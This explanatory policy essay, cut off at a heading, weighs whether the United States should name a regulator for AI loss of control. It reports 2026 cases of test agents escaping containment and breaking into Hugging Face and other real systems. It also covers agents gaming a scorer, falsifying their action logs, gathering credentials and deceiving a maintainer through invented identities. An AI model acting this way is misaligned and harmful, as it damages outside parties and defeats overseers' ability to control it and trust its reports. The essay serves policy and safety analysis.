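# Should the United States name a regulator for AI loss of control before the risk is demonstrated?

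## What would it mean to name a regulator for loss of control, and who is responsible now?

In AI policy, loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the control of its developer or user, who cannot readily stop or correct it. For decades, it was mostly a concern of computer scientists and philosophers. It became a major issue in Washington in 2026, when autonomous systems built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped their constraints and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The July breach was the first in a series of such incidents, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

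Federal agencies are responsible for the safety of cars, drugs and aircraft, but no federal statute makes any agency responsible for the risk that an advanced AI system escapes human control. Some members of Congress want to assign that responsibility to an office now. President Trump has so far resisted new regulation, and others who might eventually accept a regulator want the danger demonstrated first.

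### What counts as loss of control

A mild case came to light in October 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had asked a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. The case is borderline under the definition, because Anthropic could presumably have stopped the model at any time if it had known what the model was doing.

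The other extreme is a system that copies itself onto computers its developer does not run, resists every attempt to shut it down and does damage that people cannot undo. Nobody has observed such a system, but lawmakers have started to describe that kind of system in bills. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, defines "superintelligence" partly by the ability to enter secured systems without authorization and to keep running when a human tries to switch it off, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

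The executive branch now has an official term for events along this range. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a joint paper by the government's standards institute (NIST), its signals intelligence agency (NSA) and its civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA), defines an "SI control incident" as one or more AI agents taking significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby breaching the limits their operator set. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own with tools such as a web browser. An action can count whether or not it affects an outside party, so the visa applications would probably qualify. Actions that an attacker induced, say by hiding instructions in a web page, do not count. The paper also defines a near-miss, but it lists severity scores among the areas for future work.

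"SI" stands for super intelligence, and here it means ordinary present-day AI. On September 29, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the new term in official communications where the law allows. Terrill (2026) notes in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts find it more aspirational than accurate.

The systems at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train the model. This threshold is attractive because developers can calculate the number of operations before they start training. But training compute is only a proxy for a model's ability, and a fixed threshold does not change as frontier models advance.

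### Four things that "naming a regulator" can mean

People who argue about naming a regulator often mean different things by it. The most limited step is to assign responsibility. A law or presidential order makes a particular office answerable for the risk, so Congress knows whom to summon and companies know whom to call. This can be done without new funding. A second step is to pay for people who can test frontier models and understand the results. A third is to require companies to hand over incident reports, test results or safety plans, and to penalize those that don't. A fourth is to let an official suspend the training, release or use of a model.

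An office with only the first two powers is not a regulator in the strict sense, because it cannot impose duties on anyone. Older safety agencies tend to hold several of these powers together. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets standards. The AI bills divide the powers among departments. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary an emergency power to suspend a model, while Representative Ted Lieu's planned AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

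The separation matters because an objection to stopping power may not apply to assigning responsibility. The administration's main worry is that a slowdown would give Chinese firms an advantage. An office that can halt a training run might well cause a slowdown, but a duty to report incidents would take some of developers' staff time, and an office that is merely responsible for the risk slows nobody down. Another objection is that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules. That is a reason against detailed rules, but if anything it is a reason to pay people to learn.

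The inference also fails in the other direction, since showing that an office should be responsible for the risk does not show that it should be able to shut a company down. The four may still be linked politically, because an office, once named, may ask for money and then for powers. Someone who opposes giving it those powers therefore has a reason to oppose naming it. This argument depends on a claim about how agencies behave, which needs its own evidence.

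### Who does what in December 2026

The office closest to the subject is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its staff evaluate advanced models for safety and capabilities, and it has a part in the administration's scheme for testing frontier systems before deployment, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Trump ordered the scheme in June, and officials finished it by August 1. Its reviews are voluntary, and the White House would not say whether it would publish the text, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. CAISI's own evaluations also depend on developers' consent,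 and it cannot fine a company or delay a release.

Congress did not create CAISI. The Commerce Department set it up in 2023, under President Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in 2025. It works under its parent institute's general authority for research and standards. Because the department created the center by its own decision, it can also reorganize it without Congress. In 2026, Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage the center, and in October the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House. By November the center, which runs on $10 million a year, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Critics told AP that this could politicize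 the center's findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might raise its profile and perhaps bring it money. A statutory mandate would not have prevented all of this, but it could have specified what the center must do and whom it answers to.

Executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on September 29. The companies promised to run internal controls that monitor what their models can do, form internal teams for this work, work with independent outside auditors, and set up an independent committee to oversee the teams. Trump called the Accord "morally binding," but it seems to carry no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.

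On December 3 the signatories met administration officials and accepted some deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are to follow by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day. One of the controls is meant to ensure that models do not access digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways," which bears directly on loss of control. The Accord's published terms include no penalty for missing a deadline.

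Above both sits the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on October 4. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, chairs it. His three vice chairs run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and engineering office, and the government's personnel office. The force reports to Trump and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15, and that started a 120-day clock, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The report should therefore fall due around February 12, 2027. (Counting from the announcement would give February 1.)

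The charter mostly directs the force to study and recommend, and gives it little to enforce. The force is to review how companies now report breaches and hacks, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities," a phrase from the Wall Street Journal's account quoted in Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. It is also to examine whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify the government of such events, and to weigh the consequences of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The force has asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability," the area closest to loss of control.

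After the visa episode, the force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate delayed notification. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon vice chair, is to build the channel through which laboratories report, and that the first meeting took up no new laws or rules. The next day, NIST and its partner agencies published ten voluntary practices on incidents, including one on notifying the government. So the White House says that companies must report, but the only written federal guidance makes reporting voluntary. In remarks quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, complained that nobody knew what authority Clayton's role would have.

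The Justice Department also has a task force, announced on November 5, to coordinate enforcement against misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Most of the loss-of-control problem falls outside that purpose, because misuse involves someone who intended it. In the visa case no human intended the act, and a prosecutor would have to look for fault in how the developer ran its tests.

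State law goes further than federal law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those incidents include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, a test the visa applications would probably not have met. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties with a 72-hour deadline and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Illinois also has a frontier law. California and New York enforce their laws with civil penalties, but neither gives an official the power to halt a model.

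Congress has passed nothing comparable, before or since the November election. The bill that has advanced since then, by a Senate vote of 73 to 25 on November 9, concerns data center permits and electricity costs. The FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, but no frontier safety bill appears to have come to a vote. Several drafts are circulating in the Capitol, with no consensus on what a final law should contain or whether it should override state laws, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In its March legislative framework, the White House asked Congress to act on child protection, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education in using AI, but not on loss of control. Bills still pending when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in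 a Congress with Democratic majorities, under a president who opposes regulation.

### The two arguments

The case for naming a regulator now runs like this:

1. An advanced AI system could escape human control and do catastrophic harm that nobody can reverse.
2. A competent regulator takes years to build, and such a system may arrive sooner than that.
3. Waiting will not reliably produce a clear and survivable demonstration of the danger in time to act on it.
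4. Naming an office now costs little compared with needing one and not having it.

Therefore the United States should name one before anyone has demonstrated the risk.

The case for waiting has the same number of steps:

1. Nobody has demonstrated catastrophic loss of control, and the incidents so far did limited harm.
2. Rules for a danger that nobody understands will probably aim at the wrong thing, and will be hard to repeal.
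3. An early regulator would slow useful AI, help China catch up, and might end up serving the largest companies.
4. Existing law and voluntary commitments will do until better evidence arrives, and it will arrive in time.

Therefore the United States should wait for that evidence.

Nearly everyone agrees that no loss-of-control catastrophe has happened. They disagree about whether escapes by test models are early instances of loss of control or ordinary security failures that engineers will fix. Both sides accept that agencies take time to build, but they disagree about how much time and, above all, about when dangerous systems will arrive, which studying agencies cannot settle.

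Advocates of acting now expect the signs to get harder to read, but members of the administration expect to learn as they go. Nat Purser, of an institute that supports mandatory audits, told AP that oversight gets more difficult as models become more powerful. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, said in an interview summarized in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that safeguards would evolve along with the technology, and he pointed to existing product-liability law.

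Much of the apparent disagreement about cost comes from the word "regulator." The claim that a regulator would be cheap is most plausible for an office with responsibility and some experts, while the claim that it would slow the industry is most plausible for one that can stop a training run. Someone could agree entirely with Clayton, who told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high," and still want a named official to answer for the visa applications. Someone could also believe both that early rules misfire and that regulators take years to build.

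## Has loss of control been demonstrated?

Supporters and opponents of an early regulator mostly agree about what happened in the July breach. When they argue over whether it "demonstrated" the danger, they have different amounts of evidence in mind, and it helps to separate five grades of it:

1. Theoretical argument. There are reasons to expect that an advanced system would escape control, but nobody has watched one do it.
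2. Behaviour in designed tests. A system does something of the kind in a setting that researchers built for the purpose, and the effects stay inside that setting.
3. Unauthorized action on real systems. A system acts on outside computers or people in a way that nobody directed.
4. Serious harm. Such an action kills or injures people, or does damage on the scale of a major accident.
5. Catastrophe. People lose control permanently, or regain it only after enormous harm.

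The grades measure how much has happened, not how worrying it is. A model that defeated every attempt to shut it down in a laboratory would be lower-grade evidence than a model that sent a form to the wrong website, but it would be far more alarming.

### Argument and tests

The idea that people could lose control of machines is at least as old as Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which Alan Turing cited when he raised it, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). The modern argument goes roughly like this. Whatever goal a system has, it will do better if nobody switches it off and if it has more access, money and computing power. A system that plans well enough will work this out. Developers cannot yet make sure that a system will put deferring to people ahead of its goal. So a capable system may resist correction, and one much more capable than its developers may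 succeed. In November, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?" (Hindustan Times, *'Significant loss of control': Stuart Russell's warning about AI agents rings true*).

Each step is plausible, but the argument concerns systems that do not exist yet, and nobody can read a probability off it.

Researchers can test parts of the argument. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists several precursors that researchers now track, including whether a system can copy itself without help and whether it resists shutdown. It also separates what a system can do from how often, and why, it does it. For example, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model once broke out of a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems, but Covino, Mittelsteadt and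 O'Brien point out in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that a simulated user had told it to. The test showed that the model could break out, but not whether it would try to unprompted.

Test results can also overstate or understate the danger. A researcher can set up a test so that the alarming behaviour is almost the only move available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so a clean result may hide a dangerous ability.

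### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The best-documented real case is the July breach. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now a public product.

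METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the full report that Greenblatt summarizes, reports that about 1,200 of the agents found one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked with Redwood Research, another safety group.

METR found that the agents already had a way to produce the exam answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. Early accounts had said they were stealing the answers. The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. These efforts were pointless because OpenAI's scorer did not run the check they were trying to beat.

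The damage at Hugging Face was real but limited. The agents ran code on dozens of its servers between July 11 and 13, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face said on July 16 that it had found no tampering with its public models and had told law enforcement, but was still checking whether the agents had reached partners' or customers' data (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) said in a July 28 update to its first disclosure that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

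The agents then returned to OpenAI's internal network, where they worked from July 13 to 19 and eventually gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. Russell was referring to this when he said that OpenAI had "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure." OpenAI describes what was affected more narrowly, as a cluster that supported virtual machines for research.

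OpenAI knew none of this while the attack on Hugging Face was under way. A security alert on July 19 led it to investigate, and the next day it linked its own agents to the break-in, which Hugging Face had already made public. In late May, an internal team had noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent communicating through an improvised message board, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know what that meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

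METR's account is the most independent of these, and it is open about its limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates in scope and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. It had AI agents do much of the reading, though it says they are often unreliable. It also admits that its drafting was influenced by fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its conclusions. The investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how far the security compromise extended. So outsiders have checked how the agents behaved toward Hugging Face, but the account of the research cluster comes from OpenAI and advisers it chose, including the security firm CrowdStrike.

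### Anthropic's three breaches and the British tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. The company found six in which Claude broke into the real systems of three organizations. The earliest was in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes the cases.

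In every run, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment. In the most serious case, across four runs of the same exercise, Claude extracted credentials from a real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of its production data. In another, Claude published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, where Claude then gained further access. In a third, Claude compromised a company's web application. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything.

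The most interesting evidence is what the models did when they had reason to think that the targets were real:

- Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, recognized as much in all four of its runs and carried on.
- Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay," then talked itself back into believing that it was in a simulation.
- The newest, an internal research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped.

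Anthropic finds this cautiously reassuring but notes that three uncontrolled cases cannot establish a trend. The low overall rate, about one run in 23,500, is also inconclusive because the total includes every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, and in many of those it may have had no reason to.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found a case in its own tests on July 28. In 10 of 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, so the 19 actions represent far fewer than 19 independent events.

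That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer into approving the code, and when someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AISI discovered the activity three days after it began, shut everything down within about an hour, and found no resulting real-world harm. However, AISI thought that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on somebody being alert.

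AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But in others the agent behaved the same way when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly, so the prompt cannot be the whole explanation. AISI does not know at what point the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The name fits because a genie grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

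### The thinner cases

The evidence on later incidents is less complete. Australia opened a forensic investigation after an OpenAI agent read non-public files and wrote files to an internal government server, according to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026). The case is usually named after the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Until investigators publish their findings, outsiders cannot know whether writing those files did any damage.

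On September 20 an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed the limits on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported that month. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused most other tool-using work with its most capable models. The queries themselves could have done little harm. The incident matters because it happened two months after the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI had spent much of that time tightening its controls.

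In October Anthropic disclosed that, besides the visa applications, its agents had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder and had taken data from a state website without paying, according to *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026), an article in a small trade publication. The harm was minor, but it affected real police and a real state government.

In another October case, the research company Trajectory Labs deliberately provoked agents by giving them an impossible job, obtaining official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and telling them never to give up. About 40 of them targeted the live website of Epoch AI, the research organization behind the mathematics benchmark involved, and tried to get administrators' credentials. Some returned to the live site after the researchers had moved the experiment to a copy. Trajectory Labs identified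 the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian blog post relaying an earlier news report. Epoch could not confirm this.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. These could range from a blocked request to another incident like the one at Hugging Face, so their number is a poor measure of danger. It does suggest that there may be many more cases than the published ones, which were selected mostly by the companies.

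### A failure in the wild, or a door left open?

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, had a warning scale ready before the summer. It runs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, where the means of control are fundamentally compromised. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), published on August 6, puts the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents at Level 2 because the behaviour had moved from test environments to production systems, and because every case involved an agent acquiring access or resources that nobody had authorized. IST's analysts found AISI's case the most concerning because it also involved deception and manipulation of people.

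IST uses the term "in deployment" somewhat loosely when it describes where the behaviour appeared. The agents broke into systems that were in ordinary use, but the agents themselves were still being tested.

Covino and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, call the Hugging Face breach the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models autonomously compromising an uninvolved third party from start to finish. They compare it with a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign in 2025, in which Claude did most of the work but people directed it, and with the Mythos sandbox escape, which a simulated user had requested. No person chose Hugging Face as the target or asked for an attack. Anthropic's breaches began earlier, but Anthropic had not yet found them when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Covino and colleagues and OpenAI both call the July incident a "warning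 shot." One of the METR investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, thought it might be the last warning shot.

Law professor Kate Klonick argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) that OpenAI ran its laboratory badly, switching off its own safeguards and misconfiguring its own containment, and then described the result in a way that made its product sound formidable. Hugging Face even ended up in OpenAI's program for cyber defenders. Klonick calls this "criti-hype," historian Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so advertises them. She does not think OpenAI staged the breach, and she grants that safety researchers can claim some vindication. But she worries that lawmakers who believe in an uncontrollable machine will turn to a kill switch when they should require audits, incident reports and secure test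 environments. Dan Guido, who runs a security firm, called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off."

How well that reading fits depends on the incident:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Forbidden, but the agents obtained it | A setup error left it on | Granted on purpose |
| Filters against misuse | Reduced | Off | Off |
| First to notice | The victim | Anthropic, in a later review | AISI's security team |
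| Time before the tester noticed | 8 days after the attack on Hugging Face began | About 3 months in the earliest case | Up to 3 days |

Anthropic's incidents can fairly be attributed to open internet access, and Anthropic thinks they were closer to an operational failure than to a failure in the model. Open access also played a part in AISI's case, though it does not explain why an agent invented people to deceive a volunteer. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had no internet access until they got it for themselves, and they got it again in July after staff had rebuilt the system they had been using.

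Klonick wrote on July 29, four weeks before the main reports came out. Those reports strengthened her case against the company by showing that staff had missed signs since May. Forlini (2026) noted at the time, in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents. It still has not, so outsiders cannot tell how much the wording influenced the agents' behavior.

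The publicity explanation is weaker. Hugging Face described its intruder as an autonomous AI system on July 16, when it did not know whose system it was and had no one's product to promote. AISI sells nothing, although it has some interest in finding dangerous behaviour because that is its job.

Sceptics also point out that the public never uses models in this condition. In its full technical report, OpenAI (2026) claims that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the activity as unsafe. That may be true, but METR's investigation did not cover the safeguards. Companies also routinely test their newest models without full safeguards to learn what they can do, so the strongest systems are at times in the condition that made these incidents possible. This is a reason to worry more about laboratories than about the products on sale, and Klonick reaches roughly the same conclusion.

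On both readings, OpenAI did not control its agents, but they differ on what will happen as models improve. If the main cause was sloppy engineering, the problem should shrink as engineering improves. If the main cause was that models are getting better at defeating containment, and more persistent about it, the problem will grow unless containment or training improves faster.

The evidence so far is mixed. IST reports, citing OpenAI, that earlier models had met the same obstacle in the sandbox and given up, which favours the pessimists. Anthropic's newest model was the only one of its three that stopped, which favours the optimists. Neither observation comes from a controlled comparison. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI blames alignment, the match between what a model pursues and what its developer wants, as much as security.

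### What nobody has seen

None of the investigators reported a death or an injury. Covino and colleagues think even the Hugging Face breach probably falls below the reporting thresholds in California, Illinois and New York. People who say they are waiting for the danger to be demonstrated usually don't mean stolen credentials and a cleanup across many servers, though these are arguably already serious for the company concerned.

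In November, failures at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase briefly seemed a possible case of something worse. The Homeland Security Secretary mentioned a contact who suspected AI, but said he himself was 98 percent certain the failures were not cyberattacks. The explanations turned out to be ordinary. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reported that the aviation failure followed a router installation, the bank had a software bug, and Microsoft had run short of network capacity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could be capable of taking over the internet and doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He has unusual access, but his warning is still a forecast and belongs with the theoretical arguments.

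Catastrophe has not come close to happening. The most authoritative statement on whether it could happen now is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. The report defined loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control." It concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose that risk but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. The July breach does not overturn this conclusion, because OpenAI began stopping the runs once it noticed its agents, and it later deactivated and encrypted the model. But the report described last winter's models and predates these incidents.

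The answer is different under a looser definition. In September a United Nations scientific panel described loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI did not reliably constrain its agents in July, and for days it could not have stopped them because it did not know they needed stopping. The difference in definitions explains much of the apparent contradiction between Russell, who says that loss of control is "already" happening, and Bengio and colleagues, who say that today's systems cannot cause it.

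Experts differ widely on how likely the extreme scenarios are, according to the law blog Inside Privacy's summary of the February report. They also differ on what the agents' motives imply. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and METR's investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Nearly everything the agents did served the test. This weakens the idea of a machine with hostile plans, but it does less to weaken the theoretical argument, which assumes only that a system has a goal and a reason to gather access in pursuit of it. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group.

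Nobody yet knows whether particular training runs produced this behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse if the test had rewarded it. METR wants investigations that could answer these questions and says a full one might take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

The evidence has reached the third grade, unauthorized action on real systems. This happened several times in 2026, with models from at least two companies, and in the Hugging Face case outside investigators confirmed the agents' behaviour. The evidence has not reached serious harm or catastrophe, and the step from stolen credentials to either is still an inference. Nobody has shown that an AI system can hold out against people who know what it is doing and are trying to stop it, which the catastrophic scenario requires. Someone who says the risk has not been demonstrated may mean this and be right, even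 though the third grade was demonstrated in July. Arguing over whether the risk has been "demonstrated" resolves very little until both sides say which grade a regulator should have to wait for.

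## What are the arguments for waiting?

Most people who want to wait accept that AI agents attacked real computers in 2026. They doubt that this justifies a new regulator, and they give some or all of five reasons:

1. Governments should act on risks they can estimate, and nobody can estimate this one.
2. New rules need proof that AI adds a risk that existing policy cannot handle.
3. Existing law already reaches the harm that AI agents do.
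4. If Congress designs a body too early, it will guard against the wrong threat and be hard to undo.
5. Delay at home would hand the lead in AI to China.

Uncertainty alone is not a reason to wait. People carry an umbrella on a 30% chance of rain because it is little trouble. Those who argue for waiting because the evidence is weak therefore also need to explain the downsides of acting, which is why they usually also warn about bad rules or competition with China.

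### Nobody can estimate the risk

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton made the most careful version of this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They criticise the habit of quoting a percentage chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and consider three ways a forecaster could justify such a number to a sceptic.

One way to estimate the risk is to count past cases, as a car insurer does. But nothing like extinction by AI has happened, and the usual substitutes, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, are very weak evidence of whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. Another way is to reason from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size, but nobody has a comparable model of AI.

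Estimates of the risk rest on personal judgment, and they differ widely. In a forecasting tournament that began in 2022, AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. Among forecasters with strong records on other subjects, the median was 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

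A good record on other questions doesn't show which forecasters to trust about very rare events. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability, and another is equally good but never gives a number below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, if the two answer different questions, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart under one standard scoring rule and a trillion under another. If they answered the same questions, something like a hundred thousand would be enough, which is still impractical.

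Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on numerical estimates of AI risk, because reasonable people can reject those estimates. In their view, people who want restrictions have to justify their estimates.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that governments have time. It predicts that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, because organizations change slowly and are most cautious where mistakes are dangerous. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of work hours. Regulators can respond as dangerous uses appear, as they did by introducing new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, a stock market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part.

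The weak point in this argument for waiting is the assumption that danger comes with widespread use. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that risks arise primarily from deploying AI, not from developing it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and most of the trouble came from a model the company never meant to release, so slow adoption was no protection. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, makes a broader objection. It denies that governments can set "speculative" risks apart and give them lower priority. "Speculative" describes the state of the evidence, and a poorly understood risk may still be large.

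The best reply to the 2024 essay was a comment by a reader, Aryeh Englander, on Narayanan and Kapoor's blog, then called AI Snake Oil. He pointed out that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor had also written that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, and it is hard to see how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk.

Englander is right, but that doesn't make the percentages reliable. The essay is a good argument against using them to justify a power to stop training runs. It is a much weaker argument against naming an office, and it isn't presented as one. It recommends that governments adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and a 2025 essay by the same authors makes reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy. Paying people to test models and collect incident reports seems to do both.

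The argument is also weaker for milder kinds of loss of control. Anthropic and AISI have both counted how many of their test runs led to unauthorized actions on real systems. The rates depend heavily on test setup, but they are a start on the record of past cases that was missing in the essay's account, although there is still no such record for catastrophe.

### The precautionary principle

The opposite view is often called the precautionary principle. A mild form, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger forms put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with a risky activity. A strong version for AI would require developers to show that a new model will stay under control before they train or release it.

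Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything. A country that gives up nuclear power as a precaution may burn more coal, which also kills people. An agency that holds back a new drug prevents some side effects but leaves some patients untreated. Regulating and not regulating both carry risks, so a rule against taking unproven risks forbids both. Sunstein thinks the principle appears to give guidance only because people focus on one risk and overlook the others.

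Anyone who argues that the mere possibility of catastrophe requires a regulator faces a serious problem, because nobody can rule out that a regulator would do harm too. It might delay useful medicines or weaken the country that is most likely to develop AI carefully.

But Sunstein's objection applies equally to people who demand proof before any regulation, because they are taking precautions against regulation. Predictions that an early agency would aim at the wrong danger, or that China would pull ahead, are also forecasts, and they need as much support as forecasts of loss of control. Sunstein made an exception for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. He thought it could be reasonable to guard against the worst case, provided that people consider the burdens of doing so. That favours less burdensome measures, but it doesn't settle whether a regulator would be one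 of them.

### New rules need proof of marginal risk

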